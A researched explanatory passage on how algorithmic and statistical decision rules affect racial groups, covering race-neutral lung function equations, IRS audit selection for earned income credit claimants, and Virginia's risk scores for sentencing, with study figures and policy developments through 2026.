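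Medical decisions can conflict in the same way. A lower percentage may lead doctors to diagnose a disease earlier, but it may also make them consider a patient too frail for surgery. In a 2023 study by Bonner and colleagues, surgeons were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients when they saw race-neutral results. Some of those patients might have lost a chance of a cure, while others might have avoided complications whose risk the old equation had hidden. Life insurers may also charge more for severe lung disease.

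### The national projection

A team led by James Diao and Raj Manrai of Harvard Medical School estimated in 2024 how many people the switch could affect. They used data on 369,077 people from two US health surveys, a US heart study, the UK Biobank and the US lung transplant system. They kept each person's measured lung volumes the same and calculated the predicted volumes with both the 2012 equations and GLI Global. They then applied the same published criteria to both results and counted how many people changed category. For the national figures, they scaled up results from 17,067 people surveyed between 2007 and 2012 to represent 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79.

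This kind of simulation, *reclassification*, needs far fewer assumptions than the New York foster care model, because every lung reading is real and only the equation changes. The number of people who could change category was:

- 12.5 million for a finding of impaired breathing;
- 8.16 million for an AMA impairment rating, which guides compensation for injured workers;
- 2.28 million for eligibility to be a firefighter;
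- 413,000 for military disability compensation.

The effects on Black and white people went in opposite directions.

| Change under GLI Global | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low volumes with a normal ratio | +2.34 million (+141%) | −1.37 million (−77%) | −5.37 million (−69%) |
| Moderate or severe AMA impairment | +638,000 (+120%) | −38,000 (−18%) | −938,000 (−27%) |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 (+86%) | −181,000 (−43%) | −1.27 million (−28%) |
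| Annual VA disability payments | +$1.10 billion (+17%) | No clear change | −$0.52 billion (−1%) |

More people would lose a finding of low lung volumes than gain one, and more would become eligible for firefighting than would become ineligible. About 216,000 Black veterans would gain an average of $5,100 a year, and about 150,000 white veterans would lose an average of $3,500. Total payments to veterans would rise by an estimated $0.8 billion a year, though the uncertainty range just includes zero.

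The researchers also tested which equations better predicted 11 outcomes, including breathlessness, hospital admission and death. They used the *C statistic*. For an outcome such as death, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person who died had worse lung function than a randomly chosen person who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For death from any cause within ten years, the value was 0.620 with both sets of equations. The largest difference between the two sets for any outcome was 0.011.

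Accuracy can stay the same while millions of people change category, because the C statistic depends on how people rank, not on where a threshold falls. If predicted lung function rises by 10% for all Black patients, their order among themselves stays the same, but more of them fall below 70% of the predicted value. At a fixed threshold, the new equations correctly flagged more Black people who had the outcomes but also wrongly flagged more who did not. Among Hispanic and white people, they wrongly flagged fewer but missed more who had the outcomes.

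In the 2025 article, Khazanchi, who also worked on the projection, and colleagues cite growing evidence that race-neutral equations predict symptoms and hospital admissions better than race-based ones. The projection supports only the weaker claim that dropping race barely reduces accuracy.

Data on patients over time give some reason to think that the newly abnormal results reflect real disease. The 2025 study of lung function trajectories followed 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. With GLI Global, 19.2% of the Black patients moved from normal to abnormal, and their FEV1 declined about as fast as in Black patients whose results were abnormal under both equations. Among white patients, 15.0% moved from abnormal to normal.

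### What the projection leaves out

The projection estimates who would cross a threshold if nothing else changed, not who would lose a job or gain a payment. Diao's team acknowledges that the firefighting estimate includes people who would never apply or would fail for other reasons. The estimate covers working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, but the country has only about a million active firefighters.

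A larger problem is that the dollar totals for veterans are far too high as a forecast. If $1.10 billion is a 17.1% increase for Black veterans and $0.52 billion is a 1.15% cut for white veterans, the two groups must have been receiving about $52 billion a year for lung conditions in the model. That would be roughly half of everything VA spent on disability compensation, although respiratory conditions account for less than 5% of veterans' service-connected disabilities. The model appears to include payments to every veteran whose reading meets the criteria, whether or not they have filed a claim or became ill because of their service. Many people meet the criteria, since a ratio of 0.80 or less is enough for a 10% rating and the median in the UK Biobank was 0.77. The directions of the changes are more trustworthy, but even the percentages could differ because real claimants have sicker lungs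 than the average veteran.

Existing recipients may also be protected from cuts. In *Statement of Nina Tann* (2026), the head of VA's compensation service told Congress that a change to the rating schedule cannot reduce a veteran's existing rating unless the disability has improved. Tann was not discussing reference equations, so it is unclear whether the protection would apply to a new one. If it did, the white veterans in the projection would keep their payments and only future claimants would lose money, which would make the switch more expensive for the government in its early years. The projection also omits appeals, which could raise or lower ratings.

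Doctors' judgment can matter more than the equation. New York City's fire department does not automatically reject firefighter candidates with low readings. FDNY's *Medical Examination FAQs* (2020) says a result below 80% of predicted leads to further evaluation. The invented Black veteran would need that evaluation whether the equation put him at 75% or 68%. A doctor might order a scan or an exercise test and clear him, or find a disease that rules out the job.

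The size of the effect also depends on which equations GLI Global replaces, as *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* notes in a study of patients at a safety-net hospital. Diao's team compared GLI Global with the 2012 equations, but many organizations use older ones. New York's fire department, for example, bases its predictions on a national survey from 1988 to 1994. Results at the safety-net hospital changed in the projected direction, with fewer normal results for Black patients and more for white and Hispanic patients.

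### What to do about the thresholds

Few specialists want to keep race in the equations. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a national survey with 66 respondents, 64% preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. The argument for keeping race, or at least for waiting, is that healthy people in different groups have different average lung volumes, so a single equation may label some healthy Black people as ill. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) raises this concern and calls the long-term impact of the change "at best, uncertain". It found a false positive rate of 15% when the new equation identified patients with low volumes. But it counted a result as false if the race-specific equation disagreed, which assumes that the old equation was right. Testing that assumption would require evidence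 about the patients' health.

Khazanchi and colleagues want to remove race from the equations and rely much less on the thresholds. They argue that nobody has properly validated the percentages that separate one grade of impairment from the next. Officials adopted FEV1 as a quick substitute for exercise tests because they had thousands of claimants to assess. In early studies, exercise capacity estimated from FEV1 could differ from measured capacity by as much as 150%. Khazanchi and colleagues recommend giving more weight to symptoms and to what a person can do, and treating lung function as continuous so that a small change no longer moves someone a whole grade.

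Their criticism is especially strong when lung tests are used to decide whether someone can do a job. A firefighter has to climb the same stairs regardless of the average lung volume for their race, age or sex. Comparing a reading with those of similar healthy people can help a doctor detect disease, but it is an indirect test of whether someone can do the work.

Lung specialists have moved away from comparing people with their own racial group, but the fitness standard for firefighters has moved toward comparing people with others of their age and sex. IAFF's *NFPA 1580 What This Means for Your Department* (2026), a presentation by the firefighters' union, explains that national standards used to set one minimum for applicants and a lower one for serving firefighters, regardless of age or sex. The new minimums depend on both. For people in their twenties, the standard recommends restricting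 men who score below 12.4 on a scale of aerobic capacity and women who score below 9.6. A man and a woman who both score 10 can do the same amount of work, but the standard recommends restricting only the man. The union considers this fairer than a single minimum.

An employer could also adopt the new equation and lower its threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of 64% would restore the old limit of about 2.1 litres for the Black veteran, who would remain eligible. The same limit would apply to white applicants, who used to need 2.45 litres, so the department would accept white applicants with much weaker lungs than before. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well the old threshold measured fitness for the job, and Khazanchi and colleagues find evidence of this lacking. VA could keep its own thresholds and still pay the veteran more. With separate thresholds, each agency can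 adjust for the new equation's effect on its own decisions.

Other proposals avoid comparisons with a reference group. Doctors could diagnose blocked airways whenever the ratio is below 0.70, as many already do, or compare patients with their own earlier results. The second option would suit workers who have regular tests, but it can't help with someone's first test.

Khazanchi and colleagues want doctors and agencies to encourage people whom the old equations disadvantaged to seek new ratings. They compare this to the kidney transplant network's decision to credit Black patients with waiting time they had lost to a race-based formula. For workers whose compensation would fall, they suggest a transition period during which agencies accept both the old and the new equations. They maintain that the old ratings were no more correct than the new ones will be, but even if that is true, these workers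 would still lose income.

### What had changed by late 2026

The transplant system removed the problem for lung patients on the waiting list in 2023, when it introduced a priority score that does not include spirometry. Diao's team calculated how GLI Global would have reordered the list of 1,399 candidates in 2020, when a low FVC could still raise a patient's priority. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places on average, and white and Hispanic candidates down four. A 72-year-old Black woman's FVC would have been 65% of the predicted value instead of 75%, which would have moved her up 150 places and shortened her expected wait by more than four weeks. Spirometry can still influence whether doctors refer a patient for a transplant.

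Mass General Brigham reports in *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* that its hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, have adopted GLI Global. Since May 2025, federal rules have required healthcare organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from the tools they use in patient care, though Khazanchi and colleagues were unsure how the government would enforce the rules.

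Compensation rules have changed more slowly. In July 2024, the panel that edits the AMA *Guides* accepted a proposal from Khazanchi, Stanojevic and Bhakta to recommend GLI Global, but a year later the new text had still not appeared. Even after publication, it will not apply to every worker, because several states require older editions by law. As of July 2025, the VA and the federal workplace safety agencies still required race-based equations in some programmes.

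VA has been rewriting its rules for lung conditions for years and has not finished. In 2022 it proposed a general formula that would rate a number of respiratory conditions by lung function tests, so the choice of equation would still matter (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2022). Tann said in January 2026 that VA expected to publish the final rule by the end of the fiscal year in September. In June the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2026) still called it a proposal in a letter. In November the House of Representatives passed a bill that would put it into effect (Nieberg, 2026). The public dispute has been about cuts for veterans with sleep apnoea and tinnitus, with little attention to the equations.

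For firefighters, the standard that Diao's team used is now part of a broader one, NFPA 1580, published in 2025. According to IAFF, the new standard forbids blanket exclusions and requires an individual assessment. The doctor lists the tasks that a person cannot safely perform, but makes no recommendation about employment. In departments that follow NFPA 1580, a reading of 68% should no longer disqualify anyone automatically, which removes much of the harm projected for Black applicants. Race can still affect who needs further evaluation. According to FDNY's *Medical Examination FAQs* (2025), New York's fire department still required it in 2025 for ambulance service applicants who scored below 60% of the value predicted for their height, sex and race.

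## Choosing whom to audit at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, does not record anyone's race. Even so, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose because, among low-income families, the IRS concentrated on wrongly claimed credits rather than on the total tax that people failed to report. In simulations, targeting total unreported tax reversed the racial gap among these families and found more unpaid tax per audit, but each audit cost about ten times as much. The IRS began to cut back its audits of credits after 2023, then lost many of the staff who could have done more complex work.

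### How the IRS selects returns

Each year, Americans report their income and calculate what they owe on a tax return. In an *audit*, the IRS asks a taxpayer to prove that the return is correct. It audited about 0.5% of returns for 2014, choosing them with simple rules, tips and statistical models. It keeps the details of this process secret so that people can't adjust their returns to avoid selection. Some audit programmes rank returns by errors of every kind, and an examiner then decides which items to question. Others look for one kind of error.

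Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports working people on low and middle incomes. It goes to about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year. The credit is *refundable*, meaning that if it exceeds the tax a family owes, the government pays the family the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children but at most $496 for a taxpayer with none. To count, a child must be related to the taxpayer in one of several specified ways and live with the taxpayer for more than half the year. These rules can be hard to apply when parents live apart or relatives share a home. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the share of EITC money paid in error rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and that many of the errors are honest mistakes.

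About 19% of taxpayers claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC) in 2014, but in recent years 40% or more of individual audits have been of people who claim it. A programme called the Dependent Database selected three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. It compares returns with records such as birth certificates and custody decisions, calculates risk scores and selects returns without human review.

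The IRS conducts 94% of its EITC audits by mail, which is cheap. Auditing an EITC return costs about $23 in staff time, or $370 if the taxpayer has substantial business income. In about two-thirds of cases, the agency holds back the refund until the audit is over. This spares it the work of recovering money later, but delays a refund that a family may need for rent.

Mail audits can also look less wasteful than they are. The IRS has good reason to avoid *no-change* audits, which find nothing wrong, because they take up an examiner's time and put an honest taxpayer under stress. But if a family doesn't reply to the letter, the IRS generally disallows the credit and records an error, so the audit doesn't count as no-change. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which up to 75% of mail audits of EITC claims ended this way because the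 taxpayer did not reply, the letter never arrived or the evidence was insufficient. Some of those families may have been entitled to the money.

### Estimating audit rates by race

Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.

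Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black. Suppose also that a certain first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, a certain surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in a certain area. For someone with all three characteristics, the odds of being Black are 12/88 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The calculation treats the three clues as independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near one another.

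The researchers turned these probabilities into audit rates in two ways. The first counted the person above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, which gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. This gap of 0.81 percentage points is probably too low because each group's average includes some people from the other group. The second fitted a straight line to the relationship between the probability of being Black and the audit rate, then compared the two ends of the line. This gave a gap of 1.34 points, which is probably too high because, even among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black may have lower incomes and face more audits for that reason.

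To check that the true gap lay between these estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race. The errors went in the expected directions. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, as did estimates based on location alone. The researchers found comparable gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018. The exact ratio is uncertain, but errors in inferring race are unlikely to have created the disparity.

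Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit more often than others, which explains about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between the two groups. The IRS audited 1.45% of people who claimed the credit and 0.31% of those who did not. Differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants explain 70 to 73% of the gap, since Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited. Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Almost all of the gap came from audits by mail, and it was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents.

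### Wrong credits or total unpaid tax

Besides the returns it selects, the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers each year and checks almost every line of their returns. Elzayn and colleagues took nearly 72,000 of these random audits and used those of EITC claimants to simulate different selection rules. Each rule ranked the claimants and selected the top 1.45%, the share that the IRS actually audited.

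One rule ranked people by the predicted amount of refundable credits they had wrongly claimed. Another ranked them by the predicted total of underreported tax, whether it came from credits, hidden income or false deductions. The researchers also simulated a perfect version of each rule, which ranked people by the true amounts. No agency could use such a rule, but simulating it helps separate the effect of the goal from the effect of prediction errors.

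| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted wrong credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True wrong credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| True total | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The rules select different people because they target different mistakes. A credit claimed in error can't exceed the maximum credit, but there is no limit to the income someone can hide. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people with substantial business income who report so little of it that they appear poor enough for the EITC. These people are disproportionately non-Black. Large credit errors usually involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. Errors of this kind appeared on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'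 returns. One likely reason is that Black Americans are less often married, and people who live with an unmarried partner generally can't claim that partner's child, even if they help support the child.

At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. Black claimants tended to underreport more tax, but that does not fully explain the gap in audit rates. Group averages are also a poor guide for an agency that audits one or two claimants in a hundred and wants to recover the most tax, because it should look for the largest underreported amounts.

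Changing the target would not lead to more fruitless audits. About 90% of the returns selected for predicted total underreporting had some underreported tax, compared with 89% of those selected for predicted wrong credits. However, the IRS would catch less money in wrong credits, an average of $2,174 per audit instead of $5,144.

The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap. If the agency knew exactly which credits were wrong and chose audits on that basis, the gap would be 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was 2.0. Some of the difference may come from poor data. For example, birth records are more likely to lack information about the father when a Black taxpayer claims the child, which makes it harder to check whether the claim is valid.

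Elzayn and colleagues could not publish the details of the real selection system, so their simulation is indirect evidence of how that system works. But the rule based on predicted wrong credits produced audit rates close to the real ones, and government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who are ineligible for credits.

The random audits are also an imperfect measure of what taxpayers owe. Even a line-by-line check misses some hidden income, especially among the richest taxpayers, though this matters less for a study of EITC claimants. Auditors might also record an error when a family is entitled to a credit but can't document where a child lived. If this happened more often to Black families, the simulation would overstate their errors and make the credit-focused rules look more accurate than they are.

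### How likely an error is, or how large

A second decision is whether to predict if a return is wrong or how large the error is. Suppose the IRS can audit two of these four invented taxpayers.

| Taxpayer | Income | Chance of an error | Tax owed if wrong | Expected amount | Cost of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $22,000 | 90% | $2,000 | $1,800 | $25 |
| Ben | $30,000 | 80% | $3,000 | $2,400 | $25 |
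| Carla | $150,000 | 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $400 |
| Dev | $600,000 | 40% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 |

If the agency ranks taxpayers by the chance of an error, it audits Ana and Ben and can expect to recover $4,200, and only 15% of such audits would be fruitless. If it ranks them by expected amount, it audits Carla and Dev and can expect to recover $26,000, but 55% of such audits would be fruitless. Neither ranking uses income directly.

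Black and colleagues compared these approaches using the random audits from 2010 to 2014. In each simulation, the agency audited 0.644% of taxpayers at all income levels, the average share in those years. One model was a simple statistical classifier similar to those the IRS has used since the 1970s. The others were *random forests*, which combine many decision trees and can detect more complicated patterns. One random forest predicted whether a return understated tax by more than $200, and another predicted the amount understated.

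| Model | Tax found | Fruitless audits | Cost | Whom it selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, chance of error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion | More people at higher incomes |
| Random forest, chance of error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion | Mostly lower-middle and middle incomes |
| Random forest, amount | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion | Mainly high incomes |

The more sophisticated model was much better at predicting whether a return was wrong, but it found only half as much unpaid tax as the simple one. It selected nobody from the highest-earning 20%, although the random audits showed that high earners had the highest share of wrong returns and the most unpaid tax on average. Black and colleagues suggest that high earners' errors are harder to predict. If so, a model designed to avoid fruitless audits will tend to select people whose errors are easier to predict.

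Adding standard fairness constraints to that random forest did little to help. Training it to give non-compliant people at every income level an equal chance of an audit cut the tax found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced the tax found by only about $50 million, but the model still audited the top earners no more often than people in the middle. Predicting the amount of unpaid tax instead more than tripled the tax found and moved audits toward high earners without any fairness constraint. But far more audits would be fruitless, and the agency would have to spend about six times as much.

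### The cost of complex audits

These results depend on the agency having a fixed number of audits. If it had a fixed budget instead, it could spend the $1,400 it costs to audit Carla and Dev on 56 mail audits of people like Ana and Ben. If there were enough such people, those audits would recover about $118,000, compared with the $26,000 expected from Carla and Dev.

Black and colleagues found the same reversal when they gave the simulated agency $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on these audits in an average year. The agency found $2.2 billion when it ranked people by the predicted amount and ignored the cost of each audit, and $3.7 billion when it ranked them by the chance of error. When it chose the audits with the highest return per dollar, it found $19 to 21 billion, depending on the model, and audited low-income people almost exclusively. Audits of people in the top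 tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

The $19 to 21 billion figure is probably too high. It combines the unpaid tax found in line-by-line audits with the cost of ordinary audits, many of which are letters about a single credit. The IRS won't find everything with a $25 letter that it would with a full audit. Still, the comparison helps explain why an agency with little money audits poor people. From 2010 to 2016, as the IRS's budget shrank, the audit rate fell from about 8% to 2.2% for people earning $1 million to $5 million, but only from 1% to 0.5% overall.

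Changing the target for EITC audits would also be expensive. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. At $370 for each of those audits and $23 for the rest, the average cost would rise from about $33 to $345. The average audit would also find about $4,200 more, so the additional spending would easily pay for itself. The researchers conclude that reducing the disparity need not conflict with efficient enforcement. That is a good argument for Congress to provide more money, but an agency with a fixed budget could afford only a tenth as many EITC audits and might find less unpaid tax overall.

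The IRS could still narrow the gap, less expensively, by targeting total underreporting without increasing the share of audits that involve substantial business income. In a simulation, Black claimants' share of the audits was higher with this limit than without it, but still lower than in actual practice. The IRS could also check more business deductions by mail, which it has said it will study.

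### Whether the law requires a focus on credits

Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, must check each year whether the IRS has met the reporting rules (TIGTA, 2025). These requirements in effect set a minimum number of random EITC audits, but Elzayn and colleagues say they don't restrict how many ordinary ones the IRS conducts. Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize wrongly claimed credits over other unpaid tax.

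The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit and the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement. Some policymakers may still think it worse to receive public money by mistake than to underpay tax by the same amount. They would see recovering less money from incorrect credits as a real drawback of changing the target, even if the agency collects more overall.

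### The agency's response

In May 2023, then IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that initial findings indicated the agency might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. The IRS was considering whether to aim its audits at more than wrongly claimed payments of the earned income tax credit (EITC). In September, the IRS (2023) announced that it would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and three other refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. Tests suggested that this change would narrow the racial gap and increase the return on audits. The agency was testing two other ways of selecting tax returns claiming the EITC and promised to publish the results.

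Auditing fewer EITC claimants can narrow the overall racial gap in audit rates even if the IRS doesn't change how it selects them. Black claimants could still be about three times as likely as other claimants to be audited, but the disparity would affect fewer people.

The IRS planned to use money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to move resources to auditing wealthy people, large companies and complex partnerships. At first it had the staff to do so. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which summarizes an inspector general's report, gives these figures by fiscal year.

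| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year-end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| New audits, income above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| New audits, income up to $400,000 | – | 329,000 | 264,000 |

By January 2026, only 17,517 of these staff remained. The division that audits small businesses and self-employed people had stopped opening new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September because it did not know what resources it would have. The agency would select these kinds of taxpayers more often if it focused on total underreporting.

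High earners still faced more new audits in 2025 than in 2023, but it is unclear whether the cuts affected them more than other people. The table's counts imply that new audits fell by 26% for high earners and 21% overall, though the article also gives an overall fall of 30%, as does the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*.

The balance has shifted more clearly toward mail audits. The additional tax that examiners proposed after in-person audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount after mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025 alone. These figures don't measure how the racial gap changed, which also depends on whom the IRS selected.

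More money for complex audits looks unlikely soon. Congress has cancelled $41.8 billion of the enforcement funding in the 2022 law, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot* (2026), and the IRS used up the rest in December 2025. It expects to spend 29% less on enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year than in 2025. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of that year, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. However, most of this revenue comes from collecting existing tax bills, so it is a poor measure of how well the IRS finds unreported income.

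The agency hopes technology will make up for some of its lost staff. Its workforce fell by more than a quarter in 2025 and hardly grew in 2026, although it hired more than 4,000 people that year (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). Officials have said AI could identify audit targets more effectively and allow investigations with fewer staff, but The Accountant noted in September that they had not released comprehensive plans. The same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

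Whether better prediction makes audits fairer will depend on what the IRS's models predict. In simulations by Black and colleagues, a model that more accurately predicted which taxpayers had made an error shifted audits away from the rich. A model that predicts the size of the error would select more complicated returns, which the IRS now has fewer experienced staff to examine.

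## Virginia's risk scores for sentencing

In 2002 Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of reoffending, hoping to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison without causing more crime. Judges could decide how much weight to give the scores. They did take them into account, but they locked up about the same share of people as before, and reoffending did not fall. Being young raises a defendant's score, but judges often consider youth a reason for leniency, so they softened the score's effect on young defendants. They were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

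### How the score works

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the legislature wanted to find the 25% of drug and property offenders who posed the lowest risk and give them an alternative to prison. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission tried the first version of a risk score in pilot courts from 1997 and introduced a revised one statewide in July 2002, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

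A draft of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the commission built the risk score. The commission studied 1,500 people convicted of nonviolent offences to see what predicted a new felony conviction within three years of their return to the community. It then assigned points for the type of offence, additional offences, gender, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, and earlier felony convictions and incarceration. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added nine. The commission set the threshold so that a quarter of defendants would score below it, then raised it by three points in 2004.

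The score covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes anyone with a violent conviction. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the form and, if the total is below the threshold, ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative is usually probation, but it can be a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise face more than a year in prison.

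A judge can ignore the tick without giving a reason, because both the alternative and the usual sentence count as following the guidelines. Without a tick, a judge who wants to keep someone out of jail must explain why in writing. Most cases end in guilty pleas, so prosecutors also influence many of the sentences described here as judges' decisions.

### Little change overall

People who score just below the threshold get the tick, but should otherwise closely resemble those who score just above it. Stevenson and Doleac found that those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23% longer. The tick therefore influenced judges, although they followed it in only 44% of the cases where it applied.

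The researchers estimated the overall effect by comparing the change among eligible defendants with the change among defendants the score did not cover, from two years before the score was introduced to two years after. The estimates are in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023).

| Outcome | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0 to +9% |
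| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

The tick helped the defendants who got it, but incarceration did not fall overall because judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a warning. The draft estimates that sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, as the legislature had intended, but also 10% longer for the fifth with the highest, which it had not intended.

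In 2001, Virginia also introduced a separate risk score for sex offences. It allowed longer sentences for high scorers, but people convicted of rape then became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political criticism for leniency, the same explanation that Albright proposes for Kentucky's bail recommendations.

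Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime if the score gives judges new information, but it may have given them little. The score's C statistic, the measure of ranking accuracy used for the lung equations, was only 0.58, when guessing would give 0.5. A more complex model with far more information reached 0.59. Stevenson and Doleac considered whether prison made people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out any benefit, but found that it reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Their other explanation is that judges were unwilling to act on age, one of the score's best predictors.

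### Risk against blame

On age and past incarceration alone, a 20-year-old who has never been to jail gets 13 points, while a 45-year-old who has been there five times gets nine. This may be a reasonable prediction, since many people stop committing crimes as they grow up. But courts have long punished young people less severely because immaturity and impulsiveness make them less to blame, and every state has a separate justice system for people below a certain age.

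A single score can hide this conflict. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes a hypothetical judge who learns that a young woman is "high risk" and knows little about the scoring system except that it is "evidence-based". If the judge doesn't realize that the woman's age produced much of the score, her youth, which would normally reduce her punishment, could increase it.

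Virginia's judges partly resisted the score when sentencing young defendants. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative punishment than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Even so, introducing the score raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and lengthened their sentences by 12%.

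### If judges had always followed the score

In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the risk scores would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for the young. Their simulations use the real defendants and scores but replace some of the sentences. Every version gives people below the threshold an alternative punishment. The state never said what should happen to people above it, so some versions keep their actual sentences and others use the average for people with the same score and recommended sentence. The table shows changes in the chance of incarceration, in percentage points.

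| People below the threshold | People above the threshold | Everyone eligible | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sentence | Actual sentence | +1 | +4 | No clear change |
| No jail or prison | Actual sentence | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| No jail, or 12 months if facing prison | Actual sentence | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| No jail, or 12 months if facing prison | Average sentence | +5 | +11 | −2 |
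| No jail or prison | Average sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |

The one increase in overall incarceration is probably an artefact of averaging. Suppose judges send 84 of 100 similar people to jail for a year and release the other 16. The average sentence is about ten months, so a simulation that assigns everyone the average counts all 100 as jailed.

Defendants under 23 do worse than older defendants in every version, but in at least one they do better than they did in reality. They made up about 27% of eligible defendants. Based on the figures, the version with the largest fall in incarceration would have lowered the rate by roughly 23 percentage points for older defendants and 10 for those under 23. Strict adherence in that version would have kept more young people out of jail than the judges did, while widening the gap between young and old. In the version in the last row, incarceration of young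 people would have risen by about 4 points, much as it actually did. The effect on the young depends heavily on how the state treats high scorers, and also on how closely judges follow the tick.

Stevenson and Doleac did not simulate crime, because nobody can observe what people in prison would have done if a judge had released them.

### Racial gaps in Virginia

Race is not an input, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score below the threshold than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the racial difference in scores. The researchers still found no statewide change in racial sentencing gaps, though they could not rule out a relative increase of 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so the score may have added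 little to the gap.

Racial disparities grew in courts that relied more on the score. The draft ranks judges by how sharply their decisions changed at the threshold. In the courts of the more responsive half, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants' sentences. Their relative chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The statewide gap barely changed, so the gap in the less responsive courts probably stayed level or narrowed. The more responsive courts saw no detectable fall in reoffending, and young defendants there were harmed about as much as they were statewide.

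Stevenson and Doleac call this analysis exploratory. A single judge sees few defendants close to the threshold, so some judges may look responsive by chance.

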